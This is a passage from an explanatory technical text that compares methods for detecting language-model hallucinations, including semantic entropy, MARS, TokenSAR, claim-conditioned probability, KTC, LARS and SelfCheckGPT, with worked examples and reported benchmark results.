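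$$0.5(0.693) + 0.4(0.916) + 0.1(2.303) = 0.943$$

The difference of 0.337 nats is uncertainty about wording only. If the model had named Canberra in ten different ways, the entropy over strings would have been 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and the entropy over meanings would have been zero.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the second calculation, semantic entropy, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The hard step is grouping the answers, which relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. The program first attaches the question to both answers, because "Canberra" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything.

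The two-way test can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put the answers into separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two datasets and found it about 93% accurate on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%. If the temperature is too low, the samples hardly differ. Error detection in these experiments was best at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.

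Generating the answers takes most of the time. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions would take 90 NLI calls. The program can avoid most of these calls by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. If the samples above arrive in the order listed and the program stops at the first match, it compares 13 pairs, which takes at most 26 calls. Kuhn and colleagues report that their NLI model compares a pair faster than the main model writes one token.

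### Counts or probabilities?

The calculation above uses only the number of samples in each group, so it needs only black-box access. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy, and they used it on GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time. Their main version weights the groups by probability:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C_i} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{y \in C_j} p(y \mid x)}$$

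where $C_i$ is a group of sampled answers. The denominator makes the groups sum to 1, although the model also gives some probability to answers that never appeared. Suppose the four strings in the table have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. Counting each string once, the total is 0.80, the three cities get 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.0625, and the semantic entropy is 0.865 instead of 0.943. (The 2023 paper used another formula, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups and gives each group equal weight.)

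The choice between counts and probabilities seems to matter little, so a user without token probabilities can use counts and lose very little. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the group probabilities from both versions for five open models on four datasets. On average, turning one version into the other required moving between 0.1% and 5.3% of the probability from some groups to others.

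### How much does grouping help?

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta. For the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA and length-normalised sequence entropy had 0.802. On CoQA the values were 0.767 and 0.753. Simply counting the distinct meanings among ten answers gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA. The model's answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right.

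Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger gain. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and length-normalised entropy averaged 0.691. One likely reason is that they asked for full sentences, which can be paraphrased in more ways than the short answers in TriviaQA.

Longer passages need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by mentioning different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. (SelfCheckGPT, which has its own section below, compares each sentence directly with other sampled passages.)

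Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change with the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a model repeats the same error in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, so the method does not detect the error.

### Why ten samples are often too few

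Both papers use ten samples, as does much later work. But ten samples can easily miss some of the possible meanings, and the usual estimate assigns zero probability to any meaning not sampled. If a question has ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.303. The estimate reaches this value only if all ten samples are different, which has a probability of about 0.04%, and its average is 1.77. With fifty equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.91, but the estimate from ten samples can never exceed 2.303.

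McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with the semantic entropy from 100, which they took as the true value. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The basic idea is that if many meanings appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability already covered is

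$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once among $n$ samples. In the Canberra table only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. A standard correction based on this coverage, the Chao–Shen estimator, raises the semantic entropy from 0.943 to 1.087.

McCabe and colleagues also use the NLI model's scores to estimate how many meanings exist. Their version reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.30 to 0.89 nats, which is still large.

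The bias lowers scores most for questions with many possible answers, so it can make very uncertain questions look moderately uncertain and change the ranking of answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by AUROC, using three datasets and models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while both uncorrected versions of semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. Entropy over exact strings came third or fourth, ahead of semantic entropy. This conflicts with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, though the two papers calculate string entropy differently. The ranking still suggests that grouping answers by meaning isn't always an improvement.

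Corrections matter most when there are few samples. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) found that its gains were concentrated at the smallest sample sizes, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) found larger gains with two samples per question than with five. The latter also proposes drawing more samples for questions where the entropy estimate is still uncertain. None of this helps much if the model's answers barely vary, which *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns may happen with models trained to follow instructions, even when they are uncertain.

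### Is sampling necessary?

Aichberger and colleagues compared their single-answer score, the summed negative log-probability of the greedy answer, with five entropy estimates that each used ten samples. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three question sets. The greedy score had a mean AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best sampling method. The greedy score was best in 13 of 18 settings, but in only three of the six that asked for full sentences.

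These full-sentence tests followed the set-up of Farquhar and colleagues, but discrete semantic entropy scored only 0.57 to 0.63, far below the earlier average of 0.79. The models, datasets and judge of correctness all differed. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, which shares three authors with the greedy-score paper, shows how much the judge alone can matter. When the researchers averaged results over several language-model judges, length-normalised semantic entropy was among the best three of 14 methods in 56% of tests, and the greedy score in 38%. Judging correctness by the rule most favourable to the greedy score raised its share to 69%. A difference of 0.014 in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

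Mina Gabriel and Pei Wang go further in *The First Token Knows* and use only one position of one greedy answer. They skip any spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", then take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position of the answer itself and renormalise their probabilities. First-token confidence is

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those 100 probabilities. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For the one-word Canberra answer, with an entropy of 1.249, it is 0.73.

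A short factual answer is largely settled once the model has chosen how to begin it. After "Syd", the next token is almost certain to be "ney", whether or not Sydney is correct. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) supports this with its finding that entropy detects the first token of a hallucinated passage better than the tokens that follow.

Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They compared first-token confidence with semantic agreement, the share of ten extra samples that have the same meaning as the greedy answer. Semantic agreement uses the same grouping as semantic entropy but is a different score. The last column gives the p-value from a one-sided test of whether first-token confidence is better:

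| Dataset and model | First-token confidence (AUROC) | Semantic agreement (AUROC) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.082 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | <0.001 |
| PopQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.014 |
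| Mean | 0.820 | 0.793 | |

First-token confidence was significantly better than semantic agreement in three of the six cases, and it used one generated answer instead of eleven and no NLI calls. Gabriel and Wang reasonably conclude that it matches semantic agreement but does not beat it. Grouping samples by meaning added almost nothing on these short answers, since the share of samples that matched the greedy answer word for word already had a mean AUROC of 0.791.

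The samples contained some extra information. Combining the sample-based score with first-token confidence raised the mean AUROC by 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. This gain is nearly as large as the 0.027 gap between the two methods, though Gabriel and Wang call it small.

The experiment did not compare first-token confidence with the log-probability of the whole greedy answer, so it is unclear whether first-token confidence has any advantage over this simpler score. The judge was a larger Qwen model, which may have favoured Qwen's answers. The tests also covered only short English answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

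Longer answers are a problem for first-token confidence. If the model begins with "The capital is", the first token is "The", and the confidence is about 0.96 however uncertain the model is about the city. In a paragraph with several claims, an error could begin at many points, and the first token is at most one of them.

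## How does MARS give more weight to the words that carry the answer?

The average log-probability gives every token equal weight, so in "The capital is Canberra" the three easily predicted words mask most of the model's doubt about the city. *MARS* (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring; Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the average but gives more weight to the words that answer the question. It needs one answer, its token probabilities, and a small extra model that estimates which words matter.

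### The formula

The length-normalised score raises each token's probability to the power $1/L$ and multiplies the results. MARS replaces $1/L$ with a weight that varies from token to token:

$$\text{MARS} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)^{w_t} \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

Here $u_t$ is the importance of token $t$, a number between 0 and 1. The importances in an answer sum to 1, and so do the weights. The formula shares half of the total weight equally among the tokens and divides the other half by importance. The table applies it to the Canberra sentence, with invented importances:

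| Token | Probability | Importance | Weight | Weight × negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.135 | 0.0069 |
| capital | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.140 | 0.0028 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.0015 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.5269 |

The last column adds up to 0.538, so the MARS score is $e^{-0.538}$, or 0.584, compared with a length-normalised score of 0.779. The one-word answer "Canberra" still gets 0.40, because its only token has a weight of 1. Ideally the two answers would get the same score, since the model is equally unsure of the city in both. MARS roughly halves the gap between them.

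The difference is larger for long answers. The earlier twenty-word answer had a length-normalised score of 0.931. If "Canberra" still has an importance of 0.90 in that answer, the MARS score is 0.638. With plain averaging, the key word's weight shrinks towards zero as the answer grows, but MARS always gives it at least half its importance, which is 0.45 here.

The gap remains because half of the weight is shared equally among the tokens. Bakman and colleagues include this half so that the score reflects length as well as meaning, but they don't test any other split.

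### How MARS finds the important words

MARS measures a phrase's importance by deleting it and checking whether the rest still answers the question. A phrase-detection program first splits the answer into units such as noun phrases and verb phrases. MARS then removes one phrase at a time and gives the shortened answer to BEM (short for BERT matching), with the complete answer as the reference. BEM is a model that other researchers trained to judge whether an answer to a question matches a reference answer. It should return a probability near 0 if "Canberra" is missing and near 1 if only "is" is missing. The phrase's raw importance is one minus this probability.

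The published algorithm divides each phrase's raw importance equally among its tokens, then applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 so that the results sum to 1. This low temperature greatly exaggerates differences, so a token whose raw value is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the importance. As a result, one phrase usually has nearly all the importance. In the paper's sample outputs, "Mars" has an importance of 0.956 in "It is Mars", and "Tokyo" has 0.994 in "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan".

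Dividing a phrase's importance by its number of tokens before the softmax gives long phrases too little weight. Suppose an answer has a two-token name with a raw importance of 0.95 and a one-token phrase with 0.60. Each token of the name enters the softmax at 0.475, so the one-token phrase gets almost all the importance, even though deleting it damages the answer less. This shouldn't matter when only one phrase carries the answer, as in most trivia questions.

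Removing phrases one by one takes a separate BEM pass for each, plus a pass to find the phrases. Bakman and colleagues therefore trained a single network of 110 million parameters to do both jobs. It reads the question and the answer, and predicts whether each token begins a new phrase and how important the token is. They trained it on the answers four 7-billion-parameter models gave to about 157,000 questions, and labelled those answers using the slower procedure. Labelling took about 200 GPU-hours and training took 7. They estimate that the network adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory a 7-billion-parameter model needs.

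### MARS inside the entropy scores

MARS can replace the length-normalised score wherever a method uses it. In the Monte Carlo estimate of sequence entropy, each sampled answer's MARS score replaces its probability.

For semantic entropy, Bakman and colleagues add up the scores within each group and then average the negative logarithms of the group totals. Suppose the samples are "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney", and that "Sydney" has a probability of 0.35. With length-normalised scores, the Canberra group has a total of 0.400 + 0.779 = 1.179 and the semantic entropy is 0.443. With MARS, the total is 0.984 and the entropy is 0.533. (A total above 1 is possible because neither score is a true probability.)

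### Does the weighting improve error detection?

Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on three question sets: 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 6,642 from WebQA. Five open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters answered from memory, and GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answers. The entropy scores used five samples per question. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models, with the length-normalised version before each arrow and the MARS version after it:

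| Question set | Single answer | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 → 0.748 | 0.701 → 0.752 | 0.791 → 0.804 |
| Natural Questions | 0.673 → 0.696 | 0.664 → 0.691 | 0.720 → 0.726 |
| WebQA | 0.647 → 0.660 | 0.640 → 0.657 | 0.693 → 0.697 |

MARS did better in all 45 comparisons. The average gain for single answers was 0.028. The largest gains were 0.058 for single answers, 0.062 for sequence entropy and 0.015 for semantic entropy. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the single-answer score rose from 0.702 to 0.751 and the semantic entropy score from 0.811 to 0.822. MARS probably improves semantic entropy less because grouping answers by meaning already supplies much of the information. On average, MARS on one answer still scored lower than ordinary semantic entropy, but it needs no extra samples.

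The test conditions suited MARS. The prompt contained two worked examples, one of them "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", so it encouraged the models to repeat the question in their answers. Plain averaging does worst on such answers. All the baselines also divided by length, so MARS was not compared with the plain sum. The sum did clearly better than the average in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, so that comparison would have shown how much the importance weights contribute. Every figure comes from a single run.

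Treating phrases as units accounts for about half of MARS's gain over plain averaging when scoring a single answer. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, plain averaging had an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.725 for a version of MARS that deletes single tokens instead of phrases and 0.751 for full MARS. The corresponding figures for Mistral 7B were 0.726, 0.753 and 0.780. Words like "William" and "Shakespeare" are hard to judge separately because the answer may still be clear when either one is deleted.

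Another test varied how a phrase's importance is divided among its tokens. Giving all of it to the least probable token produced about the same AUROC as dividing it equally (0.751 in both cases), but giving it all to the most probable token reduced the AUROC to 0.699, slightly below plain averaging. The paper explains that "speare" is almost certain once a model has written "Shake", so, as with "Syd" and "ney" earlier, its probability carries little information about the answer.

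On medical questions, MARS did little for the single-answer score. Bakman and colleagues worked with two doctors to select 415 questions that have a definite answer without multiple-choice options, and put them to a medical version of Llama 2 7B. The single-answer score's AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629, which could well be chance with so few questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.629 to 0.645, a slightly larger gain than in any of the main tests. All these values are lower than those on general questions, and Bakman and colleagues suggest that this may be because medical answers need more complex explanations of several sentences. *ChemAU* (2025), which presents a system for chemistry questions, reports another difficulty with specialist text: general-purpose models for judging a word's importance fail to identify the chemistry terms that matter.

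### Weighting tokens by relevance: TokenSAR

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, had already proposed a similar score, TokenSAR. It deletes one token at a time and uses a sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. If $g_t$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the text with and without token $t$, then

$$R_t = 1 - g_t \qquad\qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \frac{R_t}{\sum_j R_j} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

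The idea came from answers whose uncertainty was mostly in unimportant words. A model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume answered "density of an object", and most of the measured uncertainty came from the word "of". When Duan and colleagues examined answers from OPT 13B, most tokens had little relevance to the meaning, but together they contributed most of the uncertainty. Plain averaging can therefore overstate a model's uncertainty as well as understate it.

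If "of" has a probability of 0.10 and the other three words have 0.90 each, the length-normalised score is 0.520. If "density" has an importance of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, MARS gives 0.669. TokenSAR, put on the same scale, gives 0.861 because it leaves out the equal share of weight that MARS gives every word, including filler words. Leaving out that share also makes TokenSAR more sensitive to mistakes in the importances.

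Bakman and colleagues show such a mistake in a long sentence about the world's tallest building. TokenSAR gives the six tokens of "The Burj Khalifa" a combined weight of about 0.15, less than the 0.19 it gives "modern engineering and architecture" at the end. Their own model gives the name an importance of 0.84. A similarity model measures how much the sentence changes, whereas BEM also takes the question into account. The example comes from the group that developed MARS, however, and TokenSAR did better than MARS in that group's later comparison, described below.

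TokenSAR's results are a reason for caution about weighting in general. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters on two question sets, using five samples per question. TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for length-normalised entropy and 0.653 for semantic entropy. But entropy based on the plain sum, with no weights and no division by length, reached 0.675. Removing the length normalisation therefore gave most of TokenSAR's improvement over length-normalised entropy, without measuring relevance.

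A companion score, SentSAR, did much better, at 0.727. It compares whole sampled answers and lowers the uncertainty of those that resemble the others. Adding the token weights to SentSAR did not improve it further (0.724).

### Looking at what the model might have written instead

MARS and TokenSAR adjust how much each token counts, but they use only the probability of the chosen token. If a model splits its probability between "doctor" and "physician", each word may have a low probability even though the fact isn't in doubt. A high weight on that word then makes the score worse. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which sorts the alternatives by meaning.

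Suppose that after "She became a" the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Relation to "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | the word chosen |
| physician | 0.20 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | contradiction |
| citizen | 0.40 | a different claim |

Only "lawyer" suggests doubt about the woman's profession. "Physician" is another wording, and "citizen" would start a statement about something else. An NLI model, the kind of classifier that groups answers for semantic entropy, compares the text ending in "doctor" with each alternative version. CCP is then

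$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of words with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

which is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, although "doctor" itself has a probability of only 0.30. The method sets CCP to 1 for function words such as "the", multiplies the values for all the words in a claim, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty.

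CCP can also solve the problem that remains with MARS in the Canberra example. Suppose that Sydney (0.35) and Melbourne (0.15) contradict Canberra (0.40), and that the remaining 0.10 belongs to a word that would start a different claim. The CCP of "Canberra" is then 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. If the alternatives to "capital" don't contradict it, the whole sentence also gets 0.44, because the easy words contribute factors of 1.

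Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on claims in biographies of 100 famous people, which they labelled with an automatic fact-checker that had access to Wikipedia. CCP's AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B and 0.71 for Jais 13B, at least 0.05 above the best other method for each model. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which returned only five alternative tokens per position, it was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the plain probability of the claim. On 100 claims from Vicuna that people had checked by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and the fact-checker 0.72. CCP did better even though it looks nothing up, but 100 claims are too few to show that it beats fact-checking in general.

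Running the NLI model on ten alternatives at every position increases the running time. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase, or 3% with a smaller NLI model, not counting the step that splits the text into claims. In *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), Dentan, Canesse and colleagues measured a 46% increase on a GPU for versions of CCP that were as accurate as their own method.

Kernel token contradiction (KTC) replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Suppose a model has written "$1," and both "699" and "499" are likely next tokens. These tokens tend to appear next to the same words, which suggests that one could replace the other and change the fact. KTC looks up each candidate's most frequent neighbours, typically three to five, and treats candidates that share many of them as contradicting each other. If one candidate is the beginning of another, KTC treats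 them as compatible, since the model can still write the rest.

The next steps combine these relations with the probabilities. Let $L_G$ be the Laplacian, a matrix that describes a network in which compatible candidates have strong links, and let $\Pi$ be a diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities. KTC computes

$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\, e^{-\tau L_G}\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\text{trace}} \qquad\qquad \text{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

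where the trace is that of the numerator, the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, and $\tau$ controls how much compatibility lowers the score. If ten equally likely candidates all contradict one another, KTC equals their ordinary entropy, 2.303. If all ten are fully compatible and $\tau$ is 0.3, it is 1.30. If one candidate has all the probability, KTC is zero whatever the relations.

Dentan and colleagues evaluated KTC on 9,359 claims in four European languages, written by 16 models. CCP had the best overall AUROC and KTC came second. KTC was better at finding a small number of errors with few false alarms. With claims ranked from most to least suspicious, KTC's average precision was 78% up to the point where it had found 20% of the errors, compared with 69% for CCP. KTC added 5.6% to the generation time and needed no GPU.

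Synonyms can also have similar neighbours, so similar neighbours don't always mean contradiction. The researchers tested KTC on 100 pairs of synonyms, and it rated them considerably more compatible than other related words. They chose KTC's settings using the same claims as in the main comparison, but those settings also did well on 4,673 further texts.

### Learning the scoring function: LARS

All these methods rely on rules that people designed. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Not Design, Learn* that such rules miss too much. In "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", both "might" and the name can have high probabilities, although "might" signals doubt. Probabilities can also differ by type of answer. Llama 2 7B gave dates higher probabilities than people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both. Weighting words by importance can't correct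 this difference, because the date or the name is the important word in each case.

An alternative, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), trains a network of about 125 million parameters to predict whether an answer is correct. The network reads the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by a code showing which of several ranges its probability falls in. Training requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and 1,000 labelled questions were enough for LARS to beat the best hand-designed score on TriviaQA.

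The table shows single-answer AUROC, averaged over five chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Test set | Length-normalised | MARS | TokenSAR | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.846 |
| Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.788 |
| WebQA | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.703 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.742 |

The WebQA score comes from LARS trained on the other two factual datasets, while the remaining rows use LARS trained on questions from the same dataset. When trained only on factual questions, LARS scored 0.626 on the maths problems, no better than TokenSAR. Much of its advantage therefore depends on suitable training data.

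The gains from MARS are much smaller here than in the original paper. For Llama 2 13B Chat, MARS did worse than the length-normalised score on all four test sets. In the original paper, the base version of the same model had the largest single-answer gain. Yaldiz and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it shows that importance weighting doesn't reliably help.

A version of LARS trained without the probabilities, using only the text of the question and answer, reached an AUROC of 0.750 for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, almost the same as MARS at 0.751. A version trained on only the probabilities reached 0.721, and the full version reached 0.851. Part of LARS's success may therefore come from recognising the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, which is useful but does not measure how certain the model was.

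### When the important word is wrong

Importance weighting makes the score depend more on the key word's probability, which helps only if that probability reflects the truth. If a model answers "The capital is Sydney" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, the length-normalised score is 0.967 and the MARS score, with the same importances as before, is 0.960. For the correct sentence, with "Canberra" at 0.40, the scores are 0.779 and 0.584. Both methods rank the wrong answer above the right one, and MARS puts them further apart.

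The importance model can't catch the error either. It uses the language model's own answer as the reference, so it gives "Sydney" high importance, as it would "Canberra", because the sentence no longer answers the question without that word. CCP also misses a false word when the language model gives little probability to the alternatives that contradict it. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that their score reflects only the language model's internal state, and that the model may have learned false statements from its training data.

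Researchers still use MARS, mostly as one score among several. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses it in conformal prediction, a technique for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) includes it in work on systems that retrieve documents and images before they answer. In a later comparison of 19 methods, Bakman and colleagues found that MARS thresholds set on one dataset worked unusually well on another. For texts with many claims, they have a language model write a question for each claim, so that MARS can score short answers.

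Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, applied MARS to OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text is public, which let them separate facts the models had seen in training from events that happened later. On multiple-choice questions without worked examples, MARS had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.65 on seen facts and 0.48 to 0.53 on unseen ones, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The chance-level results on unseen facts are partly a product of the test. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that all three models had failed in each of 11 attempts without answer options. When a model then picked the right option, it was probably guessing, and its probabilities could hardly distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones. The prompt also asked for a single letter. If they scored only that letter, its weight was 1 and MARS was just its probability, so we may learn little about importance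 weighting from these results.

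## How does SelfCheckGPT detect hallucinations without token probabilities?

SelfCheckGPT needs only a model's text, whereas MARS and CCP need the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't return. Manakul and colleagues based it on the premise that if a model has learned a fact, that fact should appear in most of its answers, while invented details are likely to differ from one answer to the next. This follows from the hypothesis about flat distributions. If a model's probabilities are spread over many occupations for John Smith, repeated sampling will produce a different occupation nearly every time.

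SelfCheckGPT randomly samples $N$ more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the answer the user will read with each new answer. A sentence's score is usually the average over the samples, and a higher score means they support the sentence less. The method needs no database or labelled examples. Because it scores sentences separately, it can also identify the doubtful parts of a long passage.

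Manakul and colleagues generated the main answer at temperature 0 using beam search, which keeps several partial answers and picks the most probable one at the end. They then drew 20 samples at temperature 1 and tried five ways of comparing a sentence from the main answer with a sample.

### Asking a language model to compare

Suppose a model writes a passage about Canberra that includes the sentence "Walter Burley Griffin designed the city", which is true. SelfCheckGPT then samples four more passages from the model. The first credits Griffin, the second doesn't mention the designer, the third credits a different architect, and the fourth says only that the winner of a competition designed the city.

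The prompt version gives a language model one sampled passage and the sentence, and asks whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average:

$$S_{\text{prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is the value for sample $n$. If the judge finds the sentence supported by the first passage, unsupported by the second and third, and gives an unclear reply for the fourth, the score is

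$$\frac{0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.625$$

This score is fairly high for a true sentence, partly because the second passage counts fully against the sentence even though it only omits the designer. The question in the prompt is whether a passage supports the sentence, so an omission has the same effect as a contradiction. As a result, a true detail that the model rarely mentions can look invented.

The judge also has to be a model that can do the comparison reliably. In early trials, a large version of GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time, but a smaller version and LLaMA could not compare the texts properly.

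### Using an NLI model

The NLI version replaces the judge with the kind of classifier that groups answers for semantic entropy. The sampled passage is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. The classifier produces a logit for each of its three labels, but the method uses only those for entailment ($z_e$) and contradiction ($z_c$):

$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

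where $r_i$ is the sentence and $S^n$ is the sample. Dropping the neutral label matters more than it might seem to. Suppose the logits for the passage that doesn't mention a designer are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. With all three labels, neutral has a probability of 0.976 and contradiction only 0.018. With the neutral label removed, contradiction rises to 0.731. A passage that is silent on the point can therefore still count heavily against the sentence.

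### Asking questions about the sentence

The question-answering version turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as "Who designed the city?" with four names to choose from. A separate model answers each question using the main answer, then again using each sample. The simplest score is the share of samples that lead to a different choice than the main answer does.

Manakul and colleagues refine this with Bayes' theorem. They assume that a sample's answer matches with probability 0.8 if the sentence is true and fails to match with probability 0.8 if it is false, and that true and false are equally likely beforehand. With $N_m$ matches and $N_n$ mismatches, the probability that the sentence is false is then

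$$S_{\text{QA}} = \frac{4^{N_n}}{4^{N_m} + 4^{N_n}}$$

for one question, and the sentence's score averages this over its questions. (The 4 is 0.8 divided by 0.2.) Some samples don't contain the answer, so another model estimates how answerable the question is from each sample, and the sample counts only to that extent. Suppose the answering model picks Griffin from the first and fourth passages, which have answerability 1 and 0.5, and other names from the second and third, with 0.1 and 1. There are 1.5 effective matches and 1.1 effective mismatches, so the score is 0.365. Simple counting would give 0.5. The silent passage now has very little influence, unlike in the prompt version.

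### Measuring similarity

BERTScore rates the similarity of two texts by comparing the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model assigns to their words. For each sample, this version of SelfCheckGPT finds the sentence most similar to the one under test:

$$S_{\text{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k B(r_i, s_k^n)$$

where $B$ is the BERTScore and $s_k^n$ is the $k$-th sentence of sample $n$. If the best matches in the four passages have similarities of 0.97, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.91, the score is 0.08. The third value illustrates a likely weakness. That passage credits the wrong architect, but its sentence differs from Griffin's by only a name, so it still looks very similar.

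### Rebuilding the probabilities from samples

The n-gram version comes closest to the token scores. An n-gram model is a simple language model that estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous $n-1$ words. The program fits one to the samples and the main answer, then computes the average or maximum negative log-probability of each sentence under the fitted model:

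$$S_{\text{avg}}(i) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \tilde{p}_{ij} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{max}}(i) = \max_j\left(-\log \tilde{p}_{ij}\right)$$

where $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of token $j$ in a sentence of $J$ tokens. Unlike the other four scores, these have no upper limit of 1. Including the main answer ensures that none of its tokens has a count of zero.

The counts can stand in for the hidden probabilities because each sample is drawn from the model's own distribution. If 1,000 samples begin "The capital is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40 as the next word, about 400 of them will continue with "Canberra". With enough samples and a long enough context, the counts would recover the hidden probabilities.

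Twenty samples are far too few to estimate a word's probability given all the words before it, because hardly any of them share more than their first few words. The n-gram model therefore has to use a very short context. The unigram model uses none, and estimates a word's probability as its share of all the words in the samples and the main answer. If there are 21 passages of 185 tokens each, or about 3,900 tokens in total, a name that appears once in every passage has a negative log-probability of 5.2, while a name that appears only once, in the main answer, has a negative log-probability of 8.3. A sentence's maximum score therefore comes from whichever of its words appears least often across the passages.

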